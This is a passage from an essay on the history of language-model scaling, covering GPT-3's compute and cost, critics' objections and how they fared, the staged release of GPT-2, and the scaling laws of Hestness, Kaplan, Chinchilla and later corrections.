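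This helped anyone planning a very large model, because a better model can make use of more chips at once. Brown and colleagues measured the noise scale during training to help choose GPT-3's batch size, which started at 32,000 tokens and grew to 3.2 million. At 3.2 million tokens per batch, training on 300 billion tokens takes about 94,000 sequential updates. With GPT-1's batch size, it would have taken 9 million. Other groups had already found by trial and error that large batches work, but the noise-scale study gave researchers a way to estimate a suitable batch size without a series of expensive trial runs.

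A run of this size also needs many kinds of specialists. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* records a discussion in which one researcher compared training GPT-3 to a large particle accelerator experiment, with separate teams for computing infrastructure, algorithms and finding problems in the model.

### Why others did not do it first

Other laboratories were also training bigger language models. Brown and colleagues calculated the compute for three of their rivals' models: BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

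| Model | Laboratory | Date | Parameters (billions) | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | About 0.35 | 6 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 | Not reported |
| RoBERTa-Large | Facebook | July 2019 | About 0.35 | 49 |
| Megatron | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 | – |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 | 382 |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 | – |
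| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 3,640 |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 | – |

GShard's parameter count isn't directly comparable. GShard was a translation system that used only a small part of its parameters for each token, so it needed far less compute than a model of the same size that used all of them. Among models that use all their parameters, GPT-3 was ten times larger than any before it.

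Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that Google's laboratories had the compute for a model like GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling as strongly as Sutskever and Amodei did. The laboratories could also have afforded it. Branwen puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and the training took only about twice as much compute as DeepMind had used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Google had published the Transformer, and its employees had helped OpenAI with the infrastructure for training GPT-2. Microsoft supplied the computers for GPT-3, but its own largest model had only 17 billion parameters.

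Some people also doubted that scaling would keep bringing large improvements. In April 2020 Bisk and colleagues, whom the GPT-3 paper quotes, pointed out that Turing-NLG had about twice as many parameters as Megatron but did only 1.5 percent better on LAMBADA. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Even Branwen had thought that returns were starting to diminish, and was surprised when GPT-3 showed otherwise.

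But the table is evidence that others believed in scale too. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes a "gold rush" for ever larger language models after BERT's success. BERT used about six times as much compute as GPT-1, and the largest published model grew about 145-fold in the 20 months between GPT-1 and Turing-NLG. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's size by the end of 2020. Growth had slowed by early 2020, however, and at the slower rate it would have taken until the second half of 2021. By this rough calculation, OpenAI was six to eighteen months ahead of the trend.

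The laboratories also wanted different things from their models. Google built BERT and T5 for fine-tuning, which worked better by the field's usual measures. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, the best fine-tuned models averaged 89.0 and few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8. T5 still held first place on some of those tasks, with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. A group that judged its work by benchmark scores had little reason to use ten times the compute on a model that would score lower. GPT-3 made sense mainly to people who wanted a model that could do many tasks without new training data. Branwen's explanation leaves out this difference in goals.

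OpenAI's belief was also based partly on its own measurements. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would bring further gains. Researchers elsewhere had published similar measurements for smaller models in 2017, but OpenAI did not publish its own until January 2020, four months before GPT-3.

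## What critics said of the bet, and how their objections fared

OpenAI's results did not persuade most outsiders at first. Branwen complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that researchers had greeted GPT-3 with little interest and some sneering. Between 2018 and 2021, critics made predictions about what large models would fail to do or what they would cost, and later models have tested those predictions. Their other objections concerned what research should value and who should control it, and benchmarks cannot settle those questions.

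### A bigger model is not a new idea

Nobody disputed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had almost the same design. Four months after GPT-2 came out, the computational linguist Anna Rogers argued in *How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards* (2019) that a better score from more data and compute is not research news. If two models differ in design, size and training text, a leaderboard can't show which design is better. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in July 2020 that GPT-3 contained no major new technology but was one of the most important AI systems ever produced.

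Branwen used the same fact to argue for scale. GPT-3 had a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018", yet it improved as forecast, so a shortage of ideas could hardly have been holding language models back. Rogers's complaint also applies less to GPT-3 than to many models of the time, because OpenAI compared eight sizes of one design. Whether such a comparison deserves as much credit as an invention depends on what one wants from research.

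Some critics also predicted that the field's effort would prove misplaced. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) feared that AI would get stuck refining one class of models and neglect riskier ideas. He opened with Chollet's December 2017 remark that vision and speech had already reached diminishing returns. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) compared the field to a climber who makes steady progress but may be on the wrong hill. Researchers who worked on grammars, and later those who worked on statistics, had also felt they were advancing until their methods ran into serious trouble. Bender and Koller admitted that only hindsight can show for certain which hill was right.

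Scaling has turned out to go very far. In November 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the formal proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But the success of scaling can't show how far other approaches could have gone, because few people had the money to pursue them.

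### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in his 2018 paper and traced many of them to a weakness he had studied in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, showing them only even numbers. The networks learned to copy even numbers, including some they hadn't been trained on, but given 15 they produced 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training had never required the last output to switch on. Adding units or layers didn't help. Marcus concluded that such networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them.

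He saw the same weakness in much larger systems. One program that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. On a reading test called SQuAD, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent when researchers added distracting sentences to the passages. Marcus also made up a word, "schmister", for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person can use the word straight after hearing its definition, but he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning this way. He thought it had little to offer on common-sense questions either, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

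Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with other tools, not abandon it. He also considered learning without labels, such as predicting the next frame of a film, and judged it useful but not a solution to these problems. Five months later OpenAI released GPT-1, which applied much the same idea to text. In 2020 the GPT-3 paper included a test like the schmister example. Given the definition of an invented word, GPT-3 could usually write a sensible sentence with it. Marcus had expected this to require a different kind of tool, but GPT-3 was a larger version of an existing method.

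Marcus's broader point is harder to judge. Training data drawn from much of the web includes something similar to almost any ordinary question, so a model's correct answer may only mean that the data now covers more cases. That matters less to users if the data covers most useful tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as filling a gap between known examples, although it was written for Lean, a program that checks each step by explicit rules and so is the kind of tool Marcus recommends.

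### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller argued from a definition of meaning, so their case did not depend on a list of failures. They call the marks or sounds of language its form. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Most such intentions concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. A language model sees only e during training, so in their view no amount of text can teach it the relation.

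In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, and one of its answers was to take a stick and punch the bear. Their paper won an award at the field's main conference in 2020, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*.

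The octopus, however, had read only the chat of two people. An octopus that had read millions of pages about bears, sticks and rope might give good advice without having seen any of them. Bender and Koller answered that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. Their answer assumes that the octopus memorises, which is their main point of disagreement with Branwen, who argued that with enough text, learning general rules takes less space than memorising.

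Bender and Koller made one easily checked forecast, which was that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", a problem GPT-2 had failed. But GPT-3, also trained only on text, got 77 percent of two-digit additions right even with no examples in the prompt. OpenAI published that result in May 2020, two months before the conference.

It is much harder to think of a result that would refute their main claim. Bender and Koller discussed translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. If these became as accurate as systems trained on pairs, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A critic could give the same reply to almost any performance. They also exempted systems that learn from more than form, such as those trained on pictures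 linked to text, or on computer code accompanied by tests of what it should output. Today's leading models learn from both, and a model that practises programming by running its code receives the information that Bender and Koller said was missing from code alone. Because the thesis is about text alone, these models can't refute it, and it tells us little about them.

### Putting GPT-3 to the test

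Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wanted to test GPT-3 themselves, but OpenAI put off their requests for access. A colleague who had access ran their prompts for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, and Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published six of the failures:

- Someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."
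- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top.
- A lawyer whose suit trousers are stained goes to court in a bathing suit.
- Asked where the clothes are that someone left at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 answered, "I have a lot of clothes."
- Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he has one, then adds that he will get a top.
- A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette ends with the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

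Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words relate to one another but nothing about the world. GPT-2 had made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-3, and they thought a hundred times more data had helped only a bit.

Defenders blamed the prompts for GPT-3's failures. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* presented some of Marcus's earlier common-sense questions as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 handled them all well. Marcus and Davis had themselves found a longer prompt that made GPT-3 call the juice safe, but they objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Together, the two sides' results were good evidence that GPT-3 had the ability but that nobody could rely on it.

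In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he expected larger models to fix such mistakes. He tried the six published prompts on the latest GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one doubtful and one wrong. Davis and Marcus replied in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that testing only old failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. They reran 80 of their original examples, and GPT-3 succeeded on 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020. It now got one question wrong, about frogs joining and leaving a log, that it had previously answered correctly.

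Their sample was too small to measure such a change, since chance could easily move the difference by seven points. They also graded strictly, failing an answer about eating soup without a spoon that they described as fine except for the suggestion to ask for a fork. Even so, they agreed that the bizarre answers had become much rarer.

GPT-4's results settled most of this argument. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 succeeded on 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, though published questions can end up in a later model's training data. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had already raised the suspicion that OpenAI was correcting particular answers, after a question that used to get wild replies began to get the same sensible one every time. Such corrections could explain success on a few famous prompts, but not the improvement on new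 problems since then.

According to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020), Yann LeCun, who then held that post, compared scaling up language models in October 2020 to trying to reach the moon by building high-altitude aeroplanes. He said that getting there "will require a completely different approach". He cited tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm co-founded by two of his former colleagues. Nabla found that GPT-3 was helpful for locating information in long documents, but that it overlooked a patient's 6 p.m. deadline when booking an appointment and gave reckless mental health advice.

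LeCun was right that GPT-3 was poor at dialogue, and more pretraining was not the main remedy. In 2022 OpenAI trained models further on people's ratings of their answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But this added a stage of training to the same kind of network, a much smaller change than going from aeroplanes to rockets. LeCun still thinks human-level intelligence needs a different design, and is working on one.

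The table sets the specific failures beside later evidence.

| Failure | Named by | What later models show |
|---|---|---|
| Can't learn a word from its definition | Marcus | Gone by GPT-3 |
| Fails when a game changes slightly | Marcus | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 |
| Can't add three and five | Bender and Koller | Gone by GPT-3 |
| Mistakes about juice, furniture and clothes | Marcus and Davis | GPT-4 solved 15 such problems |
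| Needs far more examples than a person | Marcus | Persists in pretraining, though a trained model can learn from a few examples in its prompt |
| Developers can't fully explain its answers | Marcus | Persists, with partial progress |
| Unusual inputs can fool it | Marcus | Persists |
| Users can't fully trust its answers | Marcus; Marcus and Davis | Persists, with fewer errors on ordinary questions |

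The failures that disappeared were mostly things a model could not do at all, while those that remain mostly concern how it learns and how far people can rely on it.

### "Deep learning is hitting a wall"

Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He later wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that he was criticizing the idea that larger language models would be enough to produce general intelligence. He thought developers would also need to combine them with symbolic tools, which are programs that follow explicit rules, in an approach called neurosymbolic AI. Many people took the title to mean that progress was about to stop. In Fortune in 2025, Marcus recalled a jibe from Altman: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic."

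The title of Marcus's essay was wrong as a forecast that progress would stop. He had already suggested in a 2018 paper that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and said there that he had anticipated this in 2012. He now says that people misremember the essay and that it was never about the upper limits of AI. In a review of his own predictions, he also conceded that he did not anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work.

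The narrower claim has held up better. Developers added reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and outside tools to their pretrained models. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that by late 2024 Microsoft's chief executive was suggesting that the next scaling laws might concern the compute a model uses while answering. Nobody knows how far pretraining alone would have gone, because no leading laboratory limited itself to it.

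Marcus goes further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, an April 2026 article about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A leak of its source code had revealed a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points where the program follows if-then rules. Marcus takes this as vindication and writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But the leak can't show how much the rules contribute. Measuring that would require testing the same rules with a much weaker model, and the same model without the rules. The same rules would surely not turn GPT-2 into a useful programmer. And if any language model that calls ordinary software counts as neurosymbolic, nearly every AI product does, and it is hard to see what could have proved Marcus wrong.

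Marcus still doubts the models' reliability. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point to persistent trouble with symbolic reasoning, and in November Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, added that the systems remain poor at following instructions. By then he was writing mostly about money. He had predicted in 2023 that companies using similar methods would end up in price wars with little profit, and he thinks this has happened, though he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. In September he also argued that self-regulation is not enough to make AI safe, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). His complaints about profit and safety don't depend on the technology having stalled, since a very capable model can still lose money or do harm.

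### Carbon and cost

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum started the argument about energy with *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They measured how much power a computer drew while training a model, then multiplied by the training time, by 1.58 for cooling and other overheads, and by the average carbon emissions per unit of US electricity. They estimated that training the big Transformer emitted 192 pounds of carbon dioxide, and that an automated search for a better Transformer design emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes. Journalists often reported the second figure as the emissions from training a single model.

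In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, corrected the figure to 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models when it had used small ones, and Google's chips and data centres were also more efficient than average. But Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. That was nearly twice the mistaken estimate for the search, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 within a year of that estimate. The correction relied on Google's internal data, which is a good argument for Strubell's request that researchers publish such figures.

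*Green AI* (2019), by Schwartz, Dodge, Smith and Etzioni, proposed a change in what the field rewards. They wrote the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E × D × H,

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training set and H is the number of trial runs used to choose settings. In a sample of papers from a leading language conference, 90 percent aimed at better accuracy and only 10 percent at better efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to report their compute and to treat efficiency as a main goal alongside accuracy. GPT-3 is an extreme case under their formula, because E and D were so large that OpenAI could hardly afford to raise H above one.

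Branwen mocked people who wanted to restrict the field to work that someone could do "on an old laptop running off solar panels". He wrote that GPT-3 had cost about a ten-thousandth of a Manhattan Project, which is little by the standards of big science or the military. This rebuts the objection that scaling was unaffordable. Schwartz and colleagues, however, were asking what the field should reward, which doesn't depend on what a government can afford.

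In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald, Lee and Manso made a forecast by comparing published error rates with the compute behind them and extending the trend. In a 2021 article on the same work, they wrote that halving the error on ImageNet could be expected to take more than 500 times the compute, and that reaching 5 percent would cost $100 billion. The best error rate had been about 11.5 percent, and by 2022 a Google model called CoCa had reached 9.0 percent after about five days of pretraining on 2,048 chips. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found in 2021 that at least 6 percent of the labels used to test models on ImageNet are wrong, so the forecast for 5 percent may never get a fair test.

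Thompson and colleagues were right that costs would climb steeply. Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, about 2,000 times Branwen's estimate for training GPT-3, although the $10 billion covers several models and probably much more than their final training runs. But Thompson and colleagues also thought that progress along these lines was quickly becoming unsustainable. Six years later, companies were still paying for it because they expected to sell the results. The trend line Thompson and colleagues fitted to academic benchmarks did not account for that revenue.

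### "Stochastic parrots", harm and power

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big. They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Its fluency is dangerous because readers assume that somebody means what the text says.

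Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge dataset isn't necessarily a diverse one. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training pages through links on Reddit, and a survey had found that 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. In the critics' view, nobody could properly document so much text or know what a model was learning from it. They also argued that the benefits went mostly to people who were already well off, while the environmental damage fell on places like the Maldives, whose language the models did not serve. They recommended collecting only as much data as a project could afford to document.

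Google asked the employees who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected that most of the harms it described don't depend on a model's size.

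Goldberg's objection is fair on bias, since a small model trained on the same pages would pick up many of the same associations. But people misuse a model because it is good at producing text, and GPT-3 became good at that through scale. OpenAI's own tests confirmed the worry about bias, finding that for 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a word for a man than with a word for a woman. Later training made models more careful about such things, but it also gave the companies training them more say over what a model will write.

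Some of the wider harms have occurred. Marcus (2026), in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good*, lists fake pornography made without consent, phishing, disinformation and surveillance, but says the effects on jobs have been more modest than some people expected. The list is evidence that the harms are real, but it can't show whether they outweigh the benefits, because people would still have to agree on how much weight to give each harm and benefit.

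The objection that scaling would concentrate power has proved partly right. Marcus himself observes that competition has increased and prices have fallen since 2023, so OpenAI did not get the market to itself. But few organisations can spend billions of dollars on a family of models, and the gap between company and university budgets has become a separate problem. Readers may disagree about whether what the companies have built justifies this, and a higher benchmark score is no reason for either side to change its view.

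### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest of the four models, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news and spam, and called the decision an experiment. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor at Caltech who also worked at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his response *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. LeCun asked sarcastically whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might also spread fake news.

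OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In August two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. So the full GPT-2 did no obvious damage in its first months, and withholding it delayed public access to a model of its size by at most half a year. Caution may still have been reasonable in February, when nobody knew how people would use the model. OpenAI also argued that the delay gave researchers time to study misuse and build detectors for machine-written text.

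The release itself can't show whether OpenAI acted for publicity, as critics charged. The attention certainly helped the laboratory, which was about to look for investors, but a sincere warning would have attracted attention too.

The worry about precedent proved better founded. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters at all, but sold access through its own servers. This let it block some harmful uses and also decide who could test the model for faults, so Marcus and Davis had to use a colleague's access in 2020. They called OpenAI's restriction a serious breach of scientific ethics. By their second round of tests, in June 2022, OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to the public, and they could run the prompts themselves.

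## Whether the gains from scale can be predicted

Thompson and colleagues forecast the cost of better image recognition by fitting a line to past results and extending it. Before training GPT-3, OpenAI had extrapolated in much the same way from the losses of its own small models. A laboratory needs some such guide because it gets few attempts at a run that large. The GPT-3 team, for example, found a bug in its data filter and could not afford to train the model again. If a series of cheap runs shows roughly how good the expensive model will be, the laboratory can weigh the cost against the expected performance before committing money that would otherwise be a gamble.

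A model's loss has turned out to be surprisingly predictable, but the abilities customers pay for are much harder to forecast, even when the loss is known.

### Power laws at Baidu

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported the first broad set of measurements of how error changes with dataset size. The team worked at Baidu, where Amodei had noticed steady gains from scale a few years earlier. They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on portions of their datasets, each about twice the size of the last. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on new examples. The project took about 50 years of GPU time.

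In all four fields the error followed a power law,

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β is a negative number. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope β. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent β | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 4% |
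| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 6% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 8% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 19% |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 19% |

The closer the exponent is to zero, the more data it takes to reduce error. Halving the error of the image classifier takes about nine times as many pictures, while halving the loss of the word-level language model takes nearly 40,000 times as much text. The two measures of error differ, so the comparison is rough. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why theirs were so much closer to zero.

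Better methods lowered error but did not improve the exponent, which determines how quickly error falls as training data grows. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent in language modelling. Replacing an older training procedure with Adam lowered the character model's error by about 5 percent and left the exponent nearly unchanged. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent.

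The straight line also has limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the image networks did no better than guessing. With enough data, error should stop falling, because some examples have wrong labels and some outcomes are impossible to predict, but none of the real tasks had reached that point. The largest runs did tend to have higher error than the line predicted. Hestness and colleagues blamed poor settings, and for the word models more tuning did bring the results back to the line or just above it. That explanation is convenient, though, because anyone can say that a disappointing run needed more tuning.

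### Kaplan's three formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published OpenAI's own measurements that January. They concentrated on one type of model, the Transformer trained to predict text, and varied nearly everything about it. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the embeddings (the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers). The training sets, all drawn from an enlarged WebText, ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted three formulas for the loss:

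L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in petaflop/s-days. Each formula applies only when nothing else limits the model's performance. The formula for parameters assumes plenty of text and long training. The one for data assumes a large model whose training ends when its loss on new text stops falling, and the one for compute assumes the best model size for the compute budget. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, doubling the data by about 6 percent and doubling the compute by about 3 percent. The large constants in the formulas depend on how a program splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

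For a given number of parameters, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Researchers planning a large run therefore did not have to find the perfect proportions first. The choice of architecture still mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, the LSTMs did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

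The gains also extended beyond the training collection of pages that Reddit users had liked. The loss on books and Wikipedia was somewhat higher, but it fell in parallel with the loss on that collection.

Kaplan and colleagues listed the weaknesses of their scaling laws, beginning with the lack of a theory behind them, which they wrote made it hard to know when to trust the formulas. They also found that the formulas would contradict each other at large enough scale. Their recipe for spending compute used so little extra data that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss the data formula allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of 1.7, and they expected the laws to fail there or earlier.

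Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, close to the level at which OpenAI's researchers expected the scaling trend to break down. Brown and colleagues found that the trend continued for two orders of magnitude beyond Kaplan's runs, with at most a slight departure from the line.

### A worked example

*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the formula from the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

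For GPT-3, 3,640^(−0.048) is about 0.675, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. The table extends the calculation and gives the perplexity for each loss.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Compared with GPT-3 | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 | One tenth | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 3,640 | Same | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 36,400 | 10 times | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 364,000 | 100 times | 1.39 | 4.0 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.9, a cut of roughly 10 percent. At a constant price per operation, it also multiplies the cost by ten. If GPT-3 cost $5 million, the model in the last row, with 100 times the compute, would have cost $500 million.

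Kaplan's compute formula, published four months before GPT-3, gives a loss of about 1.8 for the same amount of compute. It uses a slightly different measure of compute and is based on a different set of test pages, so the match is less close than it looks. Still, a planner in January 2020 could have predicted GPT-3's loss to within a few percent.

These losses are in nats (natural-log units), so they can't be compared directly with figures in bits. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen asked what abilities might come from a further drop of about 30 percent, which by the formula would take a thousand times GPT-3's compute. He mixed up the two units and so thought this step was smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when it would be slightly larger.

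The formula cannot hold at every scale, because with unlimited compute it gives a loss of zero, and a model with zero loss would predict every word anyone writes. Later scaling laws therefore add a constant for the part of text that no model can predict.

### Chinchilla and the split between size and data

Besides forecasting the loss, Kaplan and colleagues advised how to divide compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Other laboratories followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, AI21's Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

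The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes at each. A model that was too small could not learn enough, and one that was too big used up the budget before it had read enough text, so the loss formed a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

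L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a perfect model. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little training data. All three methods led to roughly the same rule, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times as much compute, the model should be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

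Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5 percent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The fitted formula explains these results in terms of each model's size and data.

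| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

These losses are for DeepMind's text and tokens, so they are not comparable with the 1.73 above. Gopher's extra 105 billion parameters barely reduced the loss, because nearly all the avoidable loss came from a shortage of data. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter. By the rule of thumb from this work, about 20 tokens per parameter, its compute would have been best used to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

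OpenAI forecast the loss well even though its plan was poor, because the forecast was for models built according to that plan. A scaling law describes how a particular recipe will perform with more resources, but it doesn't show whether a better recipe exists.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. Training programs usually lower the rate gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so a short run ended while the rate was still high, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to the run's length.

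Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs. They copied Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one thing at a time. If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, then a = 0.5 means that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and a higher value means that model size should grow faster than data.

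| Set-up | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with no lowering of the rate | 0.50 |

The output layer turns a network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about a tenth of the arithmetic in a large model but most of it in the smallest ones. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their counts, which made small models look much smaller than they were and made the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget than it did.

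The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens, though the smallest ones should have finished training by then. Those models had to read extra text just to get through it, which made small budgets look hungrier for data than they were. The cause that Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed made little difference. (Kaplan's published exponent was 0.73, not 0.84, because they had partly corrected for batch size.)

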